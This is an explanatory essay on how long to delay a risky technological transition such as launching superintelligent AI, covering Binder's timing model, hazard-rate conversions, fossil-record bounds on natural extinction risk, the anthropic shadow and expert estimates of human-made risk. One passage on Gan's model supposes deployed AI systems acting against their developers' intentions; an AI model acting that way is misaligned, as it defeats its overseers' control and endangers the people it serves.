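# How long to delay a risky technological transition: estimating the background hazard and the rate of safety progress

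## Which numbers decide how long to delay a risky transition?

Some technologies could destroy humanity when they are first put to full use but, if that goes well, protect it from other dangers afterwards. Most writers on the subject have in mind superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Other examples would be a biological capability that raises the risk of pandemics for a few years and then lowers it permanently, or a geoengineering project that could end the threat of climate change but could also cause a catastrophe if handled badly. Research on optimal timing is about when to take such a step, called the transition or crossing. Waiting gives people time to make the crossing safer, but it also leaves them exposed to the dangers that the technology would have removed. The catastrophes at stake are existential, meaning human extinction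 or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

AI developers face this choice now. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites an argument by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that slowing capability gains could give safety work another year or two. Whether that is too little time or too much depends on a few quantities, which a medical case illustrates.

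Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to bypass surgery on a patient with advanced coronary disease. The disease is unlikely to kill the patient on any given day, but the daily risks accumulate. The operation carries a much larger risk over a few hours, and success brings many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may become available later. Suppose, for illustration, that the operation kills 20% of patients today and will kill 18% next month, while the disease kills 2% in the month between. Operating today gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting gives 0.98 × 0.82, or 80.4%, so the patient should wait. If the disease instead kills 3% a month, waiting gives 79.5%, and the patient should have the operation now.

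How long to delay a risky transition depends on three numbers: the risk of making the transition today (p0), the rate at which preparation lowers that risk (r), and the background hazard (δ), which is the yearly rate of catastrophe from all other causes.

### State risk and step risk

The heart disease is a state risk, which builds up with the time spent in a condition. The operation is a step risk (also called a "transition risk"), which comes from making a change. The distinction appears to originate in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though some mentions are older, according to *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The page gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because unless somebody deflects them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. The total step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the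 transition takes, so it doesn't by itself give a reason to hurry or postpone.

The same page infers too quickly that most existential risk comes from transitions. It pairs state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, and reasons that human activity accounts for most of the total. But nuclear arsenals are human-made, and the danger from them grows with every year that governments keep them ready for use, so the background hazard δ has to cover human-made state risks as well as natural ones. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a related point in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Much of the literature on growth and catastrophe treats technological stagnation as perfectly safe, but they argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can also lower risk, for instance by bringing forward technical solutions.

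AI can pose both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, a deployed AI system creates state hazard every month it is in use, because it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system creates step hazard, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore spreads the same step hazard over more months and adds state hazard. A full pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the systems already in use continue to create state hazard. Anyone who applies a simpler model to such a pause has to include the hazard from those systems in δ.

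### From a probability per century to a yearly rate

Experts usually give existential risks as probabilities over a century, but timing models need a rate per year. The hazard rate links the two. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial in medical statistics, describes the hazard as the instantaneous event rate for an individual who has survived up to that moment. Unlike probabilities, hazards add up over time. In Gan's worked example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

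For a constant yearly hazard δ over T years, the conversions are:

P = 1 − exp(−δT)

δ = −ln(1 − P) / T

Health economists use the same pair of formulas. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of ways to prevent blood clots after hip and knee replacements, uses them to convert the incidence of complications over two years into yearly probabilities. A 10% risk per century gives δ = −ln(0.9)/100 = 0.00105, or 0.105% a year.

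| Probability over a century | Constant yearly hazard | Probability divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.105% | 0.100% |
| 20% | 0.223% | 0.200% |
| 50% | 0.693% | 0.500% |
| 90% | 2.303% | 0.900% |

Dividing the century risk by 100 is a reasonable approximation for risks up to about 20%, but it is badly misleading above 50%. A larger error can come from assuming that the hazard is constant. If all of a 10% century risk falls in the first twenty years, the annual hazard in those years is 0.53%, five times the figure in the table, and those are the years that matter for a twenty-year delay.

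Safety progress must also be converted to a continuous rate. If the transition risk falls by a fraction g each year, Bostrom sets r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk falls from p0 to p0·exp(−rt) after t years. A yearly fall of exactly 10% gives r = 10.5%, while a continuous rate of 10% gives a yearly fall of 9.5%.

### Binder's model

In 2021, Damon Binder set out a minimal model of when to make a risky transition. The decision-maker's only goal is to maximise the probability that humanity gets through the transition safely. This requires avoiding both a background catastrophe before the transition and a catastrophe during the transition itself.

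With a constant background hazard, the probability S of surviving until time t shrinks in proportion to itself, dS/dt = −δS, which gives S(t) = exp(−δt). If the transition risk at time t is p(t), the probability of a good outcome from crossing at that time is

W(t) = exp(−δt) · (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer pays if W is still rising. Differentiating gives

W′(t) = exp(−δt) · [−p′(t) − δ(1 − p(t))]

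The exponential is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, and W rises as long as

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > δ

The left side is the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe transition, and the right side is the hazard of waiting. The heart patient's calculation had the same form. A rise from 80% to 82% is a proportional gain of 2.5%, which is more than a monthly hazard of 2% but less than one of 3%. Gan uses a version of this condition, which weighs safety against exposure, to value a month's pause.

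Bostrom summarises the optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Safety improvement here means the proportional growth of 1 − p, the chance of a safe transition, not r, the rate at which the risk p falls. When p is already small, cutting it by a tenth hardly changes the chance of a safe transition.

If preparation lowers the risk at a constant rate, so that p(t) = p0·exp(−rt), then −p′ = rp, and waiting stops paying when rp/(1 − p) = δ. Solving for p gives the threshold risk:

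p* = δ / (δ + r)

The delay is the time the risk takes to fall from p0 to p*. Setting p0·exp(−rt) equal to p* and taking logarithms gives

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(δ + r)/δ]

If the logarithm is negative, today's risk is already below the threshold and the best delay is zero. Otherwise W has a single peak at t*, because rp/(1 − p) falls steadily as p falls. Today's risk p0 determines how far the risk still has to fall to reach the threshold, but does not affect the threshold itself.

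### The base case

Binder's example has a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls at 10% a year. The threshold is 0.001/0.101, or 0.99%, so humanity should wait while the transition carries more than about a 1% chance of catastrophe and go ahead once it carries less. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to take.

The example has no starting risk, so it yields no delay. With p0 = 10%, the delay is

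t* = 10 × ln(0.1 × 0.101/0.001) = 10 × ln(10.1) ≈ 23.1 years

Later sections compare other inputs with a base case of δ = 0.1%, r = 10% and p0 = 10%, which gives t* ≈ 23 years. These inputs are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

| Years of delay | Chance of no background catastrophe | Transition risk at crossing | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 90.0% |
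| 10 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| 23.1 | 97.7% | 0.99% | 96.7% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 0.18% | 95.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | below 0.001% | 90.5% |

In the first year of waiting, the transition risk falls by almost a full percentage point, while the background hazard adds a tenth of a point. By the twenty-fourth year, another year of preparation lowers the transition risk by only 0.09 points, slightly less than the background hazard adds. After a century, the transition is practically safe, but the accumulated background risk has offset nearly the whole gain, and humanity's chances are barely better than if it had made the transition on the first day.

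### Why a constant hazard means crossing eventually

If the background hazard never falls below some positive level, a decision-maker with Binder's goal should make the crossing at some point, however dangerous it is. The probability of surviving without crossing falls towards zero over time, so a crossing with any chance of success is better than never crossing.

The argument also sets an upper limit on the delay. The chance of a good outcome from crossing at time t is at most exp(−δt), even if the crossing has become perfectly safe by then. The chance from crossing today is 1 − p0, so a delay longer than (1/δ)·ln[1/(1 − p0)] is worse than no delay. With the base case's δ and p0, the limit is 105 years, regardless of the speed or pattern of safety progress.

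The results depend heavily on the background hazard not shrinking towards zero. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every twenty years, perhaps because governments dismantle their arsenals. The cumulative hazard over all time is then only about 0.029, so humanity has a 97% chance of surviving for ever without crossing. With the other base-case numbers unchanged, crossing at the best time raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. Crossing would still be better under Binder's goal, because survival alone does not count as reaching humanity's full potential. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would have little reason to prefer crossing to never crossing, or the reverse.

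### What the model assumes

Constant rates simplify the algebra and guarantee that looking one step ahead is enough, but that guarantee fails when progress is uneven. Suppose that safety research achieves nothing for almost ten years and then, at the end of the decade, cuts the transition risk from 10% to 1%. Waiting one year brings no gain, so by the one-step condition it is best to cross at once, with a 90% chance of success. Waiting the full ten years raises that chance to 98%. Binder notes that the condition is therefore only local. Bostrom expects real progress to be uneven, and fastest just after researchers first have the finished system to study. He also notes that the simple models leave out the possibility of tests that reveal whether a particular system is safe, in which case the launch date could depend on the results.

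The model also assumes that the decision-maker can make the transition at any time. If an attempt might simply fail, and failure does little harm, the comparison between trying now and not trying stays the same. But if nobody can build the system for another ten years, and safety improves at the base-case rate in the meantime, the deliberate delay falls from 23 years to about 13. The system is also unlikely to launch on a single day. Bostrom concedes that deployment may be gradual but thinks that the trade-off would have the same structure.

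In the model, the background hazard drops to zero after a successful crossing. If a hazard δ1 remains instead, the chance of surviving to any fixed later date is proportional to exp(−(δ − δ1)t)·(1 − p(t)), which is the earlier expression with δ − δ1 in place of δ. Waiting therefore adds risk only from the dangers that the crossing would remove.

Only survival has value in the model. All good outcomes are equally good, no outcome is worse than extinction, and what people enjoy or suffer before the transition has no weight. The usual defence of these assumptions is the size of the future. Bostrom cites his 2003 argument that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. His 2026 model drops that premise and counts the remaining years of people now alive, which makes waiting much harder to justify.

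The last assumption is that a single decision-maker acts for humanity as a whole and nobody can overtake it. Binder points out that real actors also worry about their own survival. With r at 10%, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in war would accept a transition risk of up to 9%, while humanity's threshold is 1%. He concludes that publishing a safety technique could raise existential risk if it brought the danger below the government's threshold but not below humanity's. However, publication does harm only if something better would have happened while the government waited, such as an agreement that held it back until the risk was near 1%. Suppose the technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8% and the government crosses immediately. Without the technique, and with no such agreement, it would have waited just under three years and crossed at 9%, which is worse for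 everyone.

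## What does the fossil record show about natural extinction risk?

The background hazard δ has a natural part and a human-made part. The natural part covers asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, diseases that nobody engineered and anything else that could have wiped out humanity before modern technology. Humans have never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the rate by counting past cases. They could list the natural dangers and add up the estimated chance of extinction from each, but those estimates would be very uncertain and the list might omit undiscovered dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead starts from how long humanity has already survived. This method covers all natural dangers at once, including unknown ones, but it gives only a maximum for the yearly rate.

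### From survival time to a maximum rate

Suppose humanity faces a constant natural extinction rate of μ per year. The chance of surviving t years is then exp(−μt), as in Binder's model. If μ were 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−200), which is less than 1 in 10^86. If μ were one in a million, the chance would be 82%. We can reject high rates because they make humanity's survival so improbable.

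To find the highest rate worth considering, choose a survival chance L that seems too small to accept and solve L = exp(−μt) for μ:

μ = ln(1/L) / t

The oldest anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia date from about 195,000 years ago, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set t at 200,000 years. With L at one in ten, μ is 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. With L at one in a million, μ is 13.816/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. If the true rate were higher than 1 in 14,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years.

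An earlier starting point lowers the maximum in proportion. The paper also considers starting from a Moroccan fossil with some more primitive features, from the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, and from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, which includes our species.

| Starting point | Years survived | Maximum yearly rate (survival chance one in ten) | Maximum yearly rate (survival chance one in a million) |
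|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The base case has a background hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year. The most cautious maximum in the table is 14 times lower, and the one-in-ten figure for the genus is 870 times lower. Natural extinction risk therefore accounts for at most a small part of the base-case hazard.

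If the extinction rate were exactly 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 10%. This doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is higher, unless one initially considers all rates equally likely. That assumption gives an average estimate of 1 in 200,000 a year. Teruji Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone with strong prior reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one. Survival alone also can't establish a minimum rate, because a rate of zero would make survival certain.

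Even if the rate varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. That limit applies to the present as long as today's natural risk is no higher than the average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it may well be lower, since people are now more numerous, more widespread and better equipped. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, emphasises that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments.

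### Evidence from other species

Biologists measure extinction rates per million species-years. At a rate of 1, a group of a million species loses one species a year on average. In these units, the maximum rate for *Homo sapiens* is 69 if we exclude rates that would have given the species less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving to the present. If we exclude rates that would have given it less than a one-in-ten chance, the maximum is 12. The one-in-ten maximum for the genus *Homo* is 1.2.

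Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil estimates for mammals that include 0.4 and go as high as 1.8. Estimates from molecular family trees are lower, at 0.023 for mammals and between 0.22 and 0.36 for primates, but other researchers have criticised the method. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, combined fossils, family trees and data on how fast groups of species diversify. They concluded that a typical rate may be close to 0.1, a tenth of the benchmark earlier researchers had used. However, *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a higher background rate, equivalent to 2.

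All these mammal rates are far below 12, so they support the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the rates as consistent with their upper bound, but 1.8 is higher than the genus bound of 1.2. At a rate of 1.8, a species has only a 2.7% chance of lasting two million years. The genus bound could still hold, since humans may be hardier than a typical mammal, but 1 in 870,000 is a less secure figure than 1 in 87,000.

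Our closest relatives died out faster than most mammals. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median lifespan for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) is 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for missing fossils. If the hazard was constant, the corrected median implies an extinction risk of ln(2)/970,000, or about 1 in 1.4 million, per year.

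Even this may overstate natural extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of the other species to extinction, which would be an early form of anthropogenic risk. A species can also disappear from the fossil record by evolving into another one, in which case its descendants live on.

### Evidence from known hazards

If any single natural danger caused extinction more often than the bound allows, the bound would be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compare the bound with the frequency of events that might cause extinction.

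| Event | Average interval in years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 km³ | 17,000 (newer estimate) or 1.1 million (older estimate) |
| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million |
| Vacuum collapse (a hypothetical change in the state of space itself) | more than 1 billion |

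Only the newer estimate for eruptions, 1 in 17,000 per year, comes near the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. The paper describes it as exceeding the most conservative bound, 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly lower. It is five times the 1-in-87,000 bound, and is compatible with that bound only if most such eruptions don't cause extinction. The evidence suggests that they don't. At one eruption every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about twelve. If each had carried more than a 17% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been below one in ten.

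The largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and climate records from Africa, averaged over decades, show no severe volcanic winter. This evidence counts against some researchers' view that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity. Most other great ape populations did not crash at the time either, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. If humans had been very likely to die out and survived only by luck, closely related species should have suffered more.

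The genus bound of 1 in 870,000 is strict enough that smaller asteroids matter too. Asteroids at least 1 km across strike about once every 500,000 years, so the bound can hold only if many of these impacts leave survivors. Even the older estimate for eruptions, 1 in 1.1 million, is only slightly below the bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite research that places 1 km impacts below the threshold for a global catastrophe. They claim a wide margin under the genus bound only by assuming that extinction requires much larger impacts and eruptions.

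If every asteroid of at least 5 km, flood basalt, supernova, gamma-ray burst and vacuum collapse in the table killed everyone, the combined extinction rate would be about 1 in 4.7 million a year, less than a fifth of the genus bound. This total leaves out disease, smaller asteroids, smaller eruptions and hazards nobody has identified.

The frequency of mass extinctions provides a check on natural extinction risk without requiring a list of causes. Five major mass extinctions have occurred in the past 541 million years. Including 13 lesser ones, the average is one every 30 million years, which is again far below every bound. But species often die out between mass extinctions, so this frequency can't be used as the natural extinction rate of a single species.

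### Survivorship bias and the anthropic shadow

All of this evidence could be misleading if humanity had to survive this long for anyone to be here to measure it. Thomas illustrates this survivorship bias with a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is hardly evidence for the diet, because the researcher selected people who had lived to 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, the evidence would be good. Humans can only find themselves on a lineage that survived, so they might seem more like the selected centenarians.

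*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this bias leads people to underestimate how often deadly catastrophes happen. The shadow is the set of histories that nobody can observe because they left no survivors. In a version of the paper's example, 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and the inhabitants survive an eruption 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 keep their inhabitants. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only one in eleven has an eruption in its geological record, so the record understates the true 50% chance by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier events. If an eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its record, however common eruptions were.

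There is little direct evidence for an anthropic shadow. Ćirković and colleagues looked for one in the record of impact craters. But in *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, an online discussion of their paper, a reader replotted the data and saw even less sign of a shadow than in the original graph.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test their bound against this worry. They assume that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, it still had to reach "observerhood", the ability to gather and analyse data on its own survival. They then recalculate how well each extinction rate fits a 200,000-year survival record, given that humans became observers before dying out.

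In the simplest version, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant yearly rate. If it usually arrives quickly, the correction is negligible. If it is extremely slow, the term exp(−μt) becomes (1 + μt)·exp(−μt), and the maximum rates rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The effect is this small because at a high extinction rate, the few populations that produce observers do so unusually early. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and observerhood normally takes a million. The rare species that produces observers will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so its scientists will find a much shorter history behind them than human scientists do.

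The correction becomes severe only if early observers are practically impossible. In the extreme case, where observers can't appear until 195,000 years have passed, only the last 5,000 years of survival would count as evidence. The highest annual extinction risk that leaves a one-in-ten chance of surviving would then rise to about 1 in 2,200.

The paper rejects this version as overconfident. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who attributes our existence to luck on that scale has to explain why observers could not, by luck, have appeared early instead. The paper also notes that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.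 Making art is far removed from the science needed to date fossils, so this is weak evidence about the arrival of science, but it does suggest that cultural development had no fixed timetable.

### Does the shadow exist?

Thomas argues that no correction was necessary, because the shadow argument leaves out the evidence that survival provides. The 1,000 planets all had the same known chance of an eruption, but a real geologist doesn't know the chance, so a long history without a fatal eruption is a reason to think it is low.

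In a hypothetical example, a geologist finds one eruption in eleven periods and knows that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. The chance of an eruption per period is either one in two or one in eleven. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable if the chance is one in eleven. Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as probable if the chance is one in two. This second comparison is the anthropic shadow, which by itself would suggest that the record understates the danger. Combining the two comparisons leaves a factor of about 72 in favour of one in eleven. A geologist who ignored the shadow and used only the number of eruptions would calculate the same factor. *Against anthropic shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, also concludes that the two effects cancel exactly.

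Thomas makes the same objection to the 2019 correction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the fact that humans became observers as background knowledge and ask what a survival time of 200,000 years adds to it. But if observers take a long time to appear, their existence is already evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans have survived until now and have become observers. Its probability is the chance of surviving this long, exp(−μt), multiplied by the chance that a species which survives this long has produced observers. The second factor is the same for every extinction rate μ, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rates. The original bounds therefore stand, even if observers take a fixed time to appear.

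Thomas answers the objection that nobody could have observed humanity's extinction by imagining a scientist on Mars whose existence doesn't depend on events on Earth. She could use humanity's long survival as evidence of a low extinction rate. A human scientist knows the same facts about Earth, and he learns nothing more about eruptions from being the human rather than the Martian.

The argument is persuasive but, as Thomas acknowledges, it depends on a disputed assumption. Philosophers disagree about how confident people should be in an event that affects how many observers exist. Thomas argues that they should match their confidence to the event's known chance, while others think they should also take into account that they themselves exist. The disagreement matters little for the bounds on natural extinction unless early observers were almost impossible, since the correction otherwise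 changes the maximum by less than a factor of two.

The risk of cosmic catastrophes can be checked with a method designed to avoid the anthropic shadow. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if events such as vacuum collapse were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that taking survival at face value would give 4.5 billion years instead. Both rates are negligible compared with the other hazards.

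### What counts as survival of a lineage?

The bound for *Homo sapiens* is based on the survival of one species, whereas the genus bound has a less demanding basis, because *Homo* survives as long as any of its species does. Suppose that five species of *Homo* had existed from the start and each independently faced an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. Each would have a 10% chance of lasting two million years, but the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. To bring that chance down to 10%, the rate for each species would have to be about 1 in 520,000 a year. Only one species is left today, so the relevant rate is the rate for a single species.

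It would be better to count the extinctions in the genus record too, which gives an estimate of the extinction rate rather than a maximum. *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* together lasted about 2.4 million years before dying out, and *Homo sapiens* adds 200,000 years without an extinction. Two extinctions in 2.6 million species-years is a rate of about 1 in 1.3 million per year. Three species are a tiny sample, but the result is close to the rate implied by the corrected median lifespan of hominins.

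It is also unclear where one lineage ends and another begins. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) compared models of human ancestry using modern genomes and found the best fit when two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80% and 20% of present-day ancestry. If so, either population could have died out during the separation without ending the human line. This is another reason to put more weight on the last 200,000 to 300,000 years than on the two-million-year record.

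### The disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

A count of the years a lineage has survived also misses the times it nearly went extinct. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu, Hao, Du and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the ancestors of modern humans shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. The estimate comes from the genomes of 3,154 living people and a new method, FitCoal, which infers past population sizes from how many genetic variants are rare and how many are common.

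Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argue that the crash is probably a statistical artefact. Hu and colleagues had detected it in African populations but not in others, although the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago and should share any earlier crash. Deng and colleagues constructed a population history with only a mild decline that would leave almost the same pattern of variants as the crash. When they ran FitCoal on the exact pattern expected from this history, it produced a sharp crash. Two other methods, run on genomes simulated from the same history, roughly recovered the mild decline. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the real data worse than one without it.

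The fossil evidence is no more decisive. Ashton and Stringer (2023) note in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?* that fossils and archaeological sites from the period are sparse and too old for ancient DNA. Stringer told the Natural History Museum that a severe global climate change should have left a wider gap in the record (*Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*).

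According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the bottleneck's proponents have since shown that FitCoal calculates the expected pattern of variants far more accurately than the software their critics used to construct the alternative history. They also report no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would remove one objection. In their new test, FitCoal recovered a crash from data simulated with one, but that doesn't explain why it also produced a crash from a history without one.

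The main bounds would hold even if the bottleneck was real, because it would have ended more than 600,000 years before the period on which the 1-in-14,000 and 1-in-87,000 figures depend. The genus bound would also hold. If our ancestors had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the bottleneck, and faced no other extinction risk in two million years, their average yearly risk would be 1 in 870,000, exactly the maximum under the one-in-ten threshold.

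A confirmed crash would show that natural risk can be concentrated in bad periods, which a long-term average may hide. But a population that survived for 117,000 years with little more than a thousand breeding individuals would also have been very resilient. Recovering from a bottleneck does not guarantee long-term survival, however. Late Neanderthals went through a bottleneck and expanded again, according to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, but then declined rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and disappeared.

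### What the bound leaves out

The survival record covers only extinction, but an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent collapse of civilisation. For most of the past 200,000 years there was no civilisation to collapse, and farming is only about 10,000 years old. Even if no natural disaster has ever come close to ending farming everywhere, the same formula with t = 10,000 allows a rate as high as 1 in 4,300 a year, at which farming would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. The true rate is probably much lower. If every eruption of more than 1,000 km³ caused a collapse from which humanity never recovered, such eruptions would add 0.006% a year to δ on the newer frequency estimate, a seventeenth of the base case's hazard.

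Modern conditions can also make natural events more dangerous. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have killed only a local population, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can still use their bounds on the old risk to estimate how large this effect would have to be. They calculate that if a natural disease now posed a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk at least 14-fold on their most cautious bound, and at least 870-fold on their most optimistic one. Most of that risk would then come from human activity, even though the disease was natural.

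The upper bound on natural risk doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other dangers that our ancestors never faced, so it places no limit on δ as a whole. It doesn't give a minimum either, because the survival record is compatible with a natural rate of zero. A minimum requires a separate estimate, and species lifespans are the most direct source. Biologists' background rates of about 0.1 to 2 extinctions per million species-years correspond to yearly risks between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 500,000. If humans are as vulnerable as a typical species, δ can't be lower than that even if every human-made danger disappears. If humans are hardier, as their numbers and geographic range suggest, the minimum is lower.

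## How large is the yearly extinction risk from human activity?

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are too new for the survival record to cover, so estimates of the human-made part of δ come mostly from expert judgement. With AI risk excluded, these estimates range from about 0.001% to more than 0.1% a year. Some cover only extinction, while others include permanent collapse. Most published totals include the risk from AI, which a model of when to launch AI already counts in p0.

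### The main estimates

The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, or 0.18% a year. He puts the risk from AI with goals that conflict with ours at 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers get 1 in 30 each, and "other" human-made dangers, which include nanotechnology and permanent dystopia, get 1 in 50 together. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 1 in 1,000 each. Ord offers these numbers only as orders of magnitude. According to *xrisk questions*, a collection of published estimates, his total already assumes that people will start to take the risks more seriously.

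The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the same as δ in the base case. Stern discounted the future slightly because humanity might not survive to enjoy it, not because he thought people matter less if they live later. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates omits this number because Stern did not mean it as an estimate. At a constant 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as farming has existed.

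In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), participants at an Oxford conference gave a median best guess of 19% for the chance of human extinction before 2100, or 0.23% a year. This is close to Ord's figure, but the two are not independent. Ord worked at the institute that ran the survey, and Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates.

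The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If the risk is constant over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, these equal 0.079% and 0.013% a year.

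Aird's database also contains more extreme views. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century, which implies a hazard of at least about 0.7% a year. The philosopher Will MacAskill put existential risk this century at 1%, or about 0.01% a year. Estimates from a group can also depend heavily on which average is used. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 1%, but the mean was 8% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

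### Taking AI out of the total

If the transition is the launch of superintelligent AI, the total is the wrong input for δ. It charges waiting with a danger that comes from crossing. To remove AI, assume that the causes are independent, so that the chance of surviving everything is the chance of surviving AI multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest. Over T years, the remaining yearly hazard is

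δ = [ln(1 − P_AI) − ln(1 − P_total)] / T

For Ord, this is [ln(0.9) − ln(0.833)]/100, or 0.077%. Adding up his separate non-AI causes gives 0.091% instead, because he rounds his figures.

| Source | Event | Years | Chance including AI | Yearly hazard with AI | Yearly hazard without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 | 16.7% | 0.18% | 0.08–0.09% |
| *Stern Review* | Extinction (an assumption) | 100 | 9.5% | 0.10% | No breakdown |
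| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 92 | 19% | 0.23% | 0.17% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | 78 | 6% | 0.079% | 0.040% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 78 | 1% | 0.013% | 0.008% |

The last column is approximate because medians can't be combined as exactly as one person's probabilities. For the tournament experts, the AI figure is the median estimate of 29 AI specialists, whose views may differ from those of the wider group that gave the total.

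With Ord's total as δ and the base case's other inputs, the recommended delay is 17 years. Excluding AI from his total raises the delay to 26 years.

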